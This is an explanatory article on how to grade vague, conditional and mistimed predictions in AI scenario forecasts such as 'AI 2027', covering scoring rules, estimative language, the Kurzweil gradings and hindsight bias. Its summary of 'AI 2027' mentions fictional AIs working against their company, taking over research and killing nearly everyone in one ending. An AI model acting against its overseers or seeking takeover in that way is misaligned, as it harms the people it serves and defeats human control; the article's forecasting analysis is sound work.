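# Grading Vague, Conditional and Mistimed Predictions in AI Scenario Forecasts

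## What does an AI scenario forecast claim, and what is there to grade?

A scenario forecast is a single detailed, dated story about how events might go. It describes, for example, what happens in 2024 and what that causes in 2025, whereas an ordinary forecast puts a percentage on a chosen question. To grade the story once those dates pass, a grader has to pull individual statements, called claims, out of the prose and give each a resolution, which is the decision that it came true, did not come true, or cannot be decided. Where the wording is loose, the grader also needs an operationalisation, a test that fixes what would count as true.

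In AI forecasting, graders have worked mostly on two scenarios, and the same man, Daniel Kokotajlo, led both.

### The two scenarios

The first, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), appeared on the web forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells the story of AI in five chapters, one for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote the chapters in order, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had come true. He meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In a later note he explained that he stopped because AI took over in his unfinished draft of 2027, and he found takeover difficult to write about.

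He wrote the scenario partly because working out a concrete example can teach the writer that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed. He also found most serious talk about the future too abstract, and thought most stories start from an ending and work backwards. He called the result as realistic as he could manage, but admitted to making "a bunch of stuff up" and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. He said anyone who wanted to hold that divergence against his judgment should produce their own story from 2021 that was about as detailed and more accurate. In effect, he was asking critics for a rival forecast to use as a baseline for his score.

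The second is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), published on 3 April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The story opens in mid-2025, covers 2026 in three chapters and then goes month by month through 2027, when AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans at everything. The leading company, "OpenBrain", is fictional. The website shows figures in a side panel and gives the reasoning in supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. In one, OpenBrain slows down after signs that its AI is working against it. In the other, it races on, and by 2030 the AIs have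 killed nearly everyone.

*AI 2027* states its goal on its website as "predictive accuracy". Its team also wanted to start an argument, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. They wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they also included two endings because readers might have thought the team was surer of a single ending than it was. At most one ending can come true, so a grader cannot mark the whole text correct.

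Lifland described the aim as a story as plausible as possible at its level of detail, but adding detail makes a story less likely to be entirely right. If a story makes twenty independent claims, each 80% likely, about sixteen should come true, but the chance that all twenty do is 0.8²⁰, or roughly 1%. A writer can choose the most likely event at every step, but the story will then be too calm. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, as Lifland supposed, this writer will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* had probably erred on the calm side, but also that including more wild events would have given critics more to attack.

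### Five kinds of sentence

A grader who goes through either text with a pencil will find that its sentences differ a good deal in what they offer.

Some predictions give a number and a date. In the 2024 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, the largest training run takes "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs" (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for measuring training computation). In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that AI agents of mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. The side panel for 2026 puts the revenue of OpenBrain, a fictional company, at $35 billion. Predictions like these are the easiest to grade, but a grader still has to know what each number refers to and how much error to allow. In the thread *Comments on AI 2027*, a member of the team told a critic that OpenBrain's revenue stands for roughly the highest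 revenue among the real AI companies, but conceded in a footnote that the company with the most capable AI might not earn the most. The panel also doesn't specify how far the real figure can be from $35 billion before the claim counts as wrong.

Scenarios also predict dated events. In the 2021 story, AIs learn in 2025 to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts do. In *AI 2027*, ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. Events are easier to resolve as yes or no than revenue figures are, but the Diplomacy claim doesn't specify which experts the AIs must match or under what conditions of play.

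Much of the prose is loose description. Kokotajlo wrote of 2022 that "the hype is building." *AI 2027*, in its chapter for mid-2026, describes the Chinese Communist Party as "starting to feel the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in every area). Two graders could agree on every fact about the year and still mark such a sentence differently.

The word "if" does not always make a prediction conditional. Kokotajlo wrote of 2024 that if AI was speeding up economic growth, the effect was too small to detect. There would also be no effect to detect if AI was adding nothing to growth, so a grader can ignore the condition and check whether anyone could measure an effect. By contrast, the early-2026 chapter of *AI 2027* says that China's research could go nearly 50% faster if China steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of OpenBrain's model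 Agent-1. This prediction does depend on its condition, which is not met even in the story, where Chinese spies wait and steal the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027.

Other conditions do not appear in the wording of individual predictions. Kokotajlo wrote each year on the assumption that the previous one had gone as described, so everything in his 2025 chapter depends on the events he described for 2022 to 2024. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast of arrival dates that accompanies *AI 2027*, explicitly assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

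The remaining kind is background that was already true on the day of publication. *AI 2027* states that GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, immediately before describing a fictional model trained with fifty times as much. A grader who counts the GPT-4 figure as a prediction gives the scenario credit for a fact that was already known. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which grades the earlier story, rates the difficulty of claims on a five-point scale and gives the lowest mark to those that were already common knowledge. Sometimes the author does not know that a claim is already true. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2022 people would be willing to pay for chatbots because they were fun. The next day he added a note saying he had just learned that chatbots in China already had ten million active users and a market of $420 million a year.

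A single sentence can also mix kinds of claim. In one sentence of the 2023 chapter, the biggest models grow to about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up "a significant fraction" of Nvidia's chips. The first three claims are roughly numerical, and the last is a loose description.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters who work with questions rather than stories avoid most of these troubles by insisting on two things. The forecaster states a probability *p* between 0 and 1, and the question is clear enough that the outcome *o* ends up as either 1 (it happened) or 0 (it did not). Two formulas then do most of the scoring:

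Brier score = the mean of (*p* − *o*)² over all claims

Log score = ln(the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened), also averaged over claims

The Brier score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for being certain and wrong every time, so lower is better. The log score is at most 0, and higher is better. Suppose the first of two claims comes true and the second does not.

| Probabilities for the two claims | Brier score | Log score |
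|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065 | (ln 0.8 + ln 0.7) / 2 = −0.29 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | −∞ |

The first forecaster favored the correct outcome on both claims, so they score better than the one who gave even odds. The third was certain of both claims, and under the log score, being certain and wrong once brings an infinite penalty that no later success can offset.

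The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried that forecasters would "play the system", announcing whatever earned a good score instead of what they thought would happen. He worked through ten forecasts of rain, on three of which rain fell. The forecaster scored 0.19, against 0.42 for someone who said 30% every time. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice what the formula above would give.)

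His remedy for gaming has since acquired a name. A scoring rule is proper, in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. It is strictly proper if nothing else they could state would do as well. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Someone who believes that a claim is 70% likely but states *q* can expect a score of

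0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*² = (*q* − 0.7)² + 0.21

and this is smallest when *q* is 0.7. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25, and so does retreating to 0.5. The log score has the same property.

A small change to the scoring rule can easily remove the incentive to be honest. If the penalty is the plain gap between *p* and *o* instead of the squared gap, which looks just as reasonable, the expected penalty becomes 0.7 − 0.4*q*. The forecaster then does best by claiming certainty, which has an expected penalty of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for honesty. A grader who invents a scoring scheme for a story can make the same mistake without noticing.

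Readers who compare published scores should also check whether a higher score is better or worse. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, while most later work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats it as a penalty. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that two scores are directly comparable only if both forecasters faced exactly the same situations, so the scores of two scenarios that make different claims are not directly comparable.

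Calibration is only one part of a good score. A forecaster is calibrated if claims come true about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 80% of the claims put at 80% happen. It rained on three of Brier's ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% each time would have been perfectly calibrated. But it wouldn't have helped anyone tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones. A grader needs a fair number of claims at similar probabilities to judge calibration, because a single miss at 80% is weak evidence of a poorly calibrated forecaster.

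The mode of a forecast for an arrival date is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance. They differ when a forecaster thinks something may well come soon but could also take decades. Suppose the chances are 10% for 2026, 25% for 2027, 14% for 2028, 11% for 2029, and 40% for later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. A writer with these beliefs who sets the story in 2027 sees only a 35% chance of arrival by the end of that year, and so should expect the story's date to be too early.

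*AI 2027* kept its date even though Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change", and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was published as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. Taken literally, a "median future" makes little sense, because whole futures can't be put in order from first to last the way dates can.

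### What a story leaves out

Both scores need a probability and a clear outcome. A story usually supplies neither.

The missing probability is the deeper of the two problems. A narrative sentence such as "there is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" carries no percentage. Grading every such sentence as a forecast of 100% would attribute to the authors a confidence they disclaimed. It would also reduce the Brier score to the share of claims that failed, and the log score would fall to minus infinity at the first miss. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview about the older story, Kokotajlo said that he had never been confident of every single thing in it, and that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims. *AI 2027* also includes flat statements that its authors thought improbable. As Lifland recalled on AXRP,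 the goals they gave their fictional AIs were perhaps 10% or 20% likely; they chose them because the story needed some specific goals and any specific choice would have been unlikely. The supplements give probabilities for only a few quantities, chiefly the dates of milestones, and most of the narrative has none.

The outcome of a prediction is not always clear, even after its date has passed. Kokotajlo wrote that the chip shortage would start to ease in 2024 because the industry had built "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). In the Asterisk interview, he thought he had overestimated how fast they would open, but he could not say by how much because his predictions had been "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were".

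## How can a loosely worded prediction be marked true or false?

The loose sentences in the two scenarios leave a grader with different decisions to make, depending on what the author left open.

Some words leave the degree open. In the mid-2025 chapter of *AI 2027*, "many companies" fit AI agents into their work, and a grader has to decide whether a thousand companies are many. "The hype is building," from the 2021 story, has the same problem. Words such as "everywhere" leave the scope open unless the author specifies which countries or people they cover. Other phrases lack a threshold for when they apply. In the late-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, the job market for junior programmers is "in turmoil," but the chapter doesn't specify how high unemployment must be to count as turmoil.

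Degree, scope and threshold all blur the outcome *o* in the scoring formulas, while words such as "may" and "likely" blur the probability *p*.

### Odds in words

Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, described how US intelligence analysts discovered this second problem. In March 1951 the Board of National Estimates, on which he sat, warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

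No attack came, so the same sentence would get a Brier score of 0.04 for the member who had meant 20%, 0.42 for Kent, and 0.64 for the member who had meant 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but found the distinctions too fine for the evidence analysts have. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands.

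| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate. He treated "may", "might", "could" and "perhaps" as synonyms. Under his rule, a prediction that AI may do something by 2026 carries no probability, so a grader can't score it whatever happens.

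Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was forcing a bogus precision on language, and he gave up on getting his chart printed in the back of every estimate. But part of the chart seems to match how people already use the words. Wark's companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, and much disagreement about other expressions. A grader can therefore be fairly confident in reading "probably" as 75%, but has no accepted chart for "many" or "everywhere".

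### The Kurzweil gradings

The best evidence on how far graders can diverge over such words comes from the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades in the present tense, much like a scenario forecast. Several groups have since graded it.

Kurzweil was the first to grade his predictions for 2009. In January 2010, he counted 108 of them, according to John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a total of 102 of 108, or 94%. By October, he counted 147 predictions for the same year in the same book. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and gave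 his success rate as 127 of 147, or 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers from LessWrong and Reddit to grade them. The volunteers worked through the statements in random order and marked each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and his instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He told the volunteers to count a prediction for 2009 as true if it had come true by 2011. They had to work out for themselves what a reader in 1999 would have understood by "many" or "routinely", and they were not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt.

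The nine assessors made 531 assessments, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One of them marked all 172 statements, about a third of the total, but the result barely changed when Armstrong gave each person equal weight. A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, made 204 assessments, of which 30% were true or weakly true and 57% were false or weakly false. This group could choose which statements to mark, and its instructions left out the rule about judging each statement apart from its neighbors, so differences in procedure may explain some of the gap between the groups.

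Lateness explains little of the difference between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers'. If he had not counted the "essentially correct" predictions as correct, he would still have claimed 78%, and the volunteers were already allowing two extra years.

In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, Armstrong (2020) had more help. He divided the predictions into 105 statements, and 34 people made 3,078 assessments of them. They answered "true" about 12% of the time, "weakly true" 12%, "cannot decide" 10%, "weakly false" 15%, and "false" slightly more than half the time.

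Because so many people marked the same statements, Armstrong could measure how much they disagreed. He numbered the answers from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and calculated the standard deviation for each statement, which is roughly how far a typical mark lies from the average mark. It is 0 if everyone agrees, 1.4 if the marks are spread evenly over the five answers, and 2 if half the people choose "true" and half "false". The standard deviation averaged 0.97 over the 105 statements. For example, it would be 1.0 for a statement that four people out of ten marked "false", three "weakly false", two "cannot decide" and one "weakly true".

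Armstrong described this as a medium tendency to agree, which may be generous. If the 3,078 marks are pooled, the percentages above imply a standard deviation of about 1.46. Each statement would have shown about that much spread if people had handed out the same mix of marks at random, without reading anything. Squaring the two figures and dividing gives 0.97² / 1.46² = 0.44. So at least 44% of the variation in the marks came from people judging the same statement differently, and at most 56% came from differences between the statements. (It is "at least" because averaging the standard deviations before squaring them understates the disagreement.)

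The assessors agreed completely on only five statements, all of which concerned virtual reality and were marked "false". One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye, and another was that an all-enveloping simulation of touch would be widely available and "fully convincing". Assessors can agree more easily that a prediction is false, because one that fails on the most generous reading fails on all the others too. A unanimous "true" would have required satisfying the strictest assessor, and even Kurzweil's most accurate statement averaged 1.3.

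In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, assessors disagreed most (with a standard deviation of 1.7) about the prediction that computation would be "everywhere" and that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspected that they disagreed about how broadly to read those two phrases. The second-largest disagreement (1.6) was about the prediction that electronic devices would have "fully replaced" rotating disks. Armstrong thought this was simply false, but said the word "fully" might have caused the disagreement. More than 46% of the assessors could not decide whether it was now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions. Some readers thought this had been obvious long before 1999.

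### Why graders disagree

One reader of Armstrong's results for 2009, commenting under *Assessing Kurzweil*, listed differences in charity among the reasons why volunteers might reject predictions that Kurzweil accepted. Whether graders call a vague sentence basically true or basically false depends on how charitable they are, and strangers are likely to be less charitable to Kurzweil than he is to himself. For example, Kurzweil marked his prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" correct on the grounds that people carried phones and music players in their pockets and pinned small iPods to their blouses.

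Rennie's article in IEEE Spectrum contains a good argument against reading a prediction too generously. Kurzweil told an audience in February 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Rennie pointed out that if smartphones and tablets are enough to make that true, it was already true when Kurzweil said it, since such devices had been on sale for years. A grader can apply the same test to other predictions and reject any reading under which the prediction was already true when its author made it.

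Graders may also not know the facts. Kurzweil complained that some of his critics didn't know the current state of technology, which was changing quickly at the time. By his account, no phone on the market could translate speech in June 2009, but by December translation apps were among the most popular. The same commenter thought Kurzweil could also be wrong about the facts, by believing new technologies were more widespread than they were. The commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence to see how much their marks changed. Someone who changes a mark was probably missing a fact, while someone who doesn't is more likely to be interpreting the prediction's wording differently.

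People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what a prediction's words mean. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and defended this by citing an analysts' forecast that one type would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie cited a market survey with a forecast of about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by the same year, but called the chips a niche product.

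Another commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that a thing is "common" if nobody is surprised to see it and "typical" if people would be surprised by its absence. Kurzweil seemed to use "typical" for things that are unsurprising and "common" for anything on sale. He had predicted that people would "typically" have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he rated this essentially correct, partly by counting each processor core as a separate computer.

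Even a sentence without such an adverb can leave the degree open. Scenarios contain many sentences of the form "X is Y", which could mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or that it was Y once.

### Fixing a test

A grader can handle a loosely worded prediction by writing a more precise version and grading that, though the meaning can change a lot in the process. For example, in the late-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, junior software engineers are in trouble because "the AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree" (computer science). A user of Manifold, a website where people trade on predictions with play money, made this claim an option in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. Another user asked how the option would resolve and what prevented it from being true already. The creator answered that it would count as true if, by the end of 2026, there was an established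 consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer.

The option makes a different claim from the sentence in *AI 2027*. A degree includes theory that many junior engineers rarely need, and the job includes things that no course teaches, such as working out what a manager wants. The option also adds the word "fully", though in the scenario people who can manage and quality-control teams of AIs are "making a killing", so the AIs evidently still need supervision. The creator also made the answer depend on what people agree on rather than on what AI can do. If AI could pass every exam in the curriculum but employers were still arguing about whether to hire graduates, the sentence in *AI 2027* would be true and the option would resolve as false. In March 2026 traders gave the option a 48% chance, but we can't infer from this how likely they thought the original claim was.

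Some tests distort the prediction less. In the same market, the creator had to decide whether revenue for 2026 meant the total from January to December or the annualized rate at the end of the year, and chose the total. The choice matters a good deal, because if a company's revenue triples over a year at a steady pace, the year's total is only about 61% of the annualized rate at the end. But both are ordinary meanings of "annual revenue", so the creator was choosing between two readings of the claim, whereas no ordinary reading of the sentence about the degree includes a consensus among employers.

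A detailed written test can also leave unclear how well an AI must perform. The creator of Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* required the AI to take a task described in ordinary language, edit the code, write tests, submit the changes, and go back and forth with managers, like someone "just out of undergrad". The test didn't specify how good a new graduate is at this work. In January 2026 the creator resolved the question as no, explaining that it still wasn't useful to hand Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a junior developer's amount of work and then just review the result. One trader objected that this was not the written criterion, and that the best AI setups were no worse than the median new graduate. Another trader had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to do a task that they thought anyone worth hiring could do easily.

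Something similar happened with Manifold's *Will AI surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027?*, another question about *AI 2027*. Its creator decided that the AI must be able to replace any human developer in all their technical work. A trader agreed with this decision but thought the resolution criteria had implied something different.

If a grader can't find a faithful test for a claim, they can leave it out. Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists in *Futurist predictions*, set aside the dates in one set of forecasts as "too vague to score". This is honest and easy, but the score then covers only an author's most precise claims, so an author who is vague when unsure will look better than they should.

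### Asking readers what a sentence conveys

The alternative is to keep the author's wording and measure how people understand it. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues tried this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), using fourteen documents about international politics. Nine came from Stratfor, a private intelligence company; three came from Jane's, a publisher of military analysis; and two were US National Intelligence Estimates, the kind of document Kent's board used to write.

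The researchers listed the events that each document forecast, in words close to the original, and left out any that depended on a condition. At least three experienced professionals then estimated the probability that the document conveyed for each event. They were to go by the text and ignore their own opinions. The researchers averaged these estimates. Other people, who never saw the documents or the probabilities, researched and judged whether each event had occurred. The forecasts could then be scored like any others.

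A 2007 estimate forecast that outside actors would not be "a major driver of violence" in Iraq. Two readers took this to mean a probability of 80% and 85%, and the third gave no figure. One judge decided that the forecast had failed and the other didn't know, so it was recorded as a failed forecast with a probability of 83%. The readers inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% from another forecast, about whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The judges contradicted each other on the outcome, so that forecast got no score.

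The fourteen documents yielded 237 events, and most readers could name a probability for each of them except one. The three people who read everything agreed fairly well on the probabilities, with a correlation of 0.70, though one averaged 71% and another 62%. The two judges agreed on 79% of the events for which both gave a verdict. In the end, 115 events counted as having happened, 72 counted as not having happened, and 50 remained unresolved.

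The documents were reasonably well calibrated. Of the 51 events that readers judged about 90% likely, 41 happened. Across all probability levels, the share of events that came true differed from the inferred probability by an average of 11 percentage points. Lehner and colleagues put the average difference at about 15 points for the political experts in psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, who had given numerical probabilities on clearly worded questions.

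The average error was less impressive at 0.36, measured as the absolute difference between *p* and *o*. Answering 50% every time would give 0.50. The researchers did not think this meant much. People who write such documents skip the easy calls and mostly write about things they expect to happen, so 61% of the inferred probabilities fell between 0.7 and 0.9. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only says 75% can expect an error of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. Scenario writers also write mostly about what they expect, so a similar score for one of them would be just as uninformative.

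Readers who know how things turned out may read more confidence into the forecasts that came true. This could have affected eleven of the documents, which the readers saw years later. But for three Stratfor forecasts for 2011, the readers gave their figures near the start of the year, before most of the events could have happened. Calibration for these was off by 13 points, about the same as the 15 points for comparable older documents. This is somewhat reassuring, though one group had only 52 forecasts and the other 59.

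The researchers' treatment of the judges is harder to accept, because it assumes that each question has a right answer. If each judge gives that answer with probability *a*, independently of the other, they will agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 79% then implies that *a* is about 88%, and correcting for errors at this rate hardly changed the results. But two people who disagree about whether something was a "major driver" of violence may know the same facts and draw the line in different places, as Kurzweil and Rennie did over three-dimensional chips.

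Averaging also protects vague authors from bad scores. If readers can't tell whether a sentence means 20% or 80%, the average is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. An author who clearly stated an 80% chance and was wrong would get a worse score of 0.64.

A grader can combine the two remedies, as Lehner and colleagues suggested, by writing precise event statements with clear outcomes and then asking readers what probability the document conveys for each. The grader can then apply the same list of events to several forecasts. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) used a version of this method to compare analysts' reports with a prediction market on events from those reports.

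Nobody in these studies applied the method to a scenario, which would add two difficulties. First, much of a scenario depends on earlier parts of the story, and Lehner and colleagues left out conditional events. Second, the intelligence documents contained words such as "likely" that readers could use to estimate probabilities, whereas *AI 2027* consists mostly of flat statements in the present tense. A reader who goes by the sentence alone might put the protest in Washington at 95%, while one who has also read the authors' remarks about their uncertainty might say 30%. Either could fairly claim to be reporting what the text conveys.

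## When may a prediction be reinterpreted after the event?

Most graders interpret a loosely worded prediction after its date, when they already know which reading would make it come true. They can't avoid interpreting it then, because some ambiguities only become apparent when something unexpected happens. For example, few readers of *AI 2027* would have asked in advance whether a chatbot's outburst counts if users had partly provoked it. Graders therefore need a way to tell a fair reading from one chosen to make the prediction look correct.

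### How experts explain failed forecasts

Much of the evidence on excuses comes from Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from political experts and went back to them once the outcomes were known. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) reported two studies of professional observers of world politics. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly went another way.

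In one study, Tetlock surveyed experts about the past. Some believed, for example, that states always join forces against any state that grows too powerful, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked them to consider whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept up the attacks on British airbases and radar stations. The experts rated whether Göring could have kept up the attacks, whether Germany would then have won the battle, and whether world history would have been very different as a result. They resisted the counterfactuals that threatened their theories. They seldom denied that the first step was possible, and more often argued that history would have ended up in much the same place.

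In the other study, which concerned forecasts, experts who had been wrong often argued that their predictions had almost come true. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa, and thought it might well have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

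The coup may have come close to succeeding, and Tetlock warned against treating every such defense as bias. But the contrast between the studies gives more reason to suspect bias than either result alone. Experts with a strong liking for simple, settled answers were especially likely to reject claims that something almost happened when those claims threatened a theory, and to accept them when they helped defend a forecast. Experts who relied heavily on these defenses also tended to stay as confident as before, although that would be partly justified if their forecasts had truly come close.

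Tetlock cataloged seven defenses in a 2005 book, which LeCompte reviewed chapter by chapter in *Expert Political Judgment*. The examples on the right are invented for a forecast that AI would automate programming by 2027.

| Defense | What a forecaster might say |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "The benchmark measured the wrong skill." |
| An unlikely outside shock | "A war cut off the supply of chips." |
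| Almost right | "One more training run would have done it." |
| Off on timing | "It will happen in 2029." |
| The future is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast technology." |
| The right mistake | "It was safer to warn people too early." |
| Bad luck | "I said 70%, and the other 30% happened." |

Any of these defenses can be true. A forecaster who says 70% should expect to be wrong three times in ten. But the experts applied the defenses unevenly. According to LeCompte, they claimed near misses for themselves but didn't allow their rivals to do the same, and they remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate.

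The defenses also seem to have kept the experts from learning. Tetlock compared how much they changed their minds with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. After a failed forecast, the experts he called hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, made 19% of the required change. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, made 59%. So if a miss should have reduced someone's confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical hedgehog would have reduced it only to about 74%, and a typical fox to about 62%. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

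Some defenses of a prediction, such as "be patient", can be repeated forever. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock described supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. Some told critics to be patient, others suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal had been the right mistake to make. *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks, includes an old name for this, an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

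### Misremembering a forecast

Experts may also defend forecasts they never made, because people's memories of their own predictions shift toward what happened. Fischhoff and Beyth tested this with students in Israel in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; journal publication 1975). Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, credits their study and another by Fischhoff with launching the scientific study of hindsight bias.

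Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with their original probabilities, reconstructing any they had forgotten. After that, the students marked which events they believed had happened.

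About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had, which could easily be chance.

The errors were large. For events that students believed had happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted this line to the typical answers, in percentages:

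remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

A student who had given an event a 20% chance would typically remember, after it happened, having given it about 61%. Scoring the remembered figure instead of the original would improve the forecast's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.15.

It can be reasonable to decide after an event that it was more likely than it had seemed. Fischhoff and Beyth gave the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each color, so the chance that the fifth will be blue is 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which is some evidence that the urn contains more blue balls than red. If all mixes were equally likely to begin with, the best estimate of the chance of blue is now 57%. But a grader has to score the 50% that a forecaster gave before the draw.

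Anyone can look up what a published scenario said, but its writers can still misremember what they meant. The risk is greatest where they gave no number. Trying to ignore the outcome doesn't help much. Fischhoff and Beyth described an earlier experiment in which people who knew how events had turned out tried to answer as if they didn't. Their answers were closer to those of other people who knew the outcomes than to those of people who didn't.

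### Questions to ask of a new reading

These findings suggest four questions for a grader who is tempted by a reading that nobody mentioned before the event.

A grader can ask four questions before accepting a new reading of a prediction. The first is whether the reading was in the text before the event, since words written in advance can't have been changed to fit the outcome. The second is whether the grader would have accepted the reading if it had lowered the score, which guards against allowing near misses only for one's own side. The third is whether a neutral reader would have chosen it. Ideally this reader wouldn't know the outcome, because people are bad at setting aside what they know. The fourth is whether the prediction could still have failed on this reading. If not, it can't be shown wrong, like a claim that undiscovered weapons may still be found.

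A grader can usually check directly what the text says and whether the prediction could have failed. The other two questions are about what people would have done, and the best evidence for answering them is often how the same grader treated other predictions.

### The spirit of a prediction

In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded the chapters of their own scenario that cover 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it also reviews the story passage by passage.

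One passage describes coding AIs that "increasingly look like autonomous agents rather than mere assistants", taking instructions through Slack or Microsoft Teams and making substantial changes to code on their own. The authors called it fairly accurate. They thought the "spirit" was correct because people were using agents more and more autonomously, though they didn't think people had used them especially heavily in Slack or Teams.

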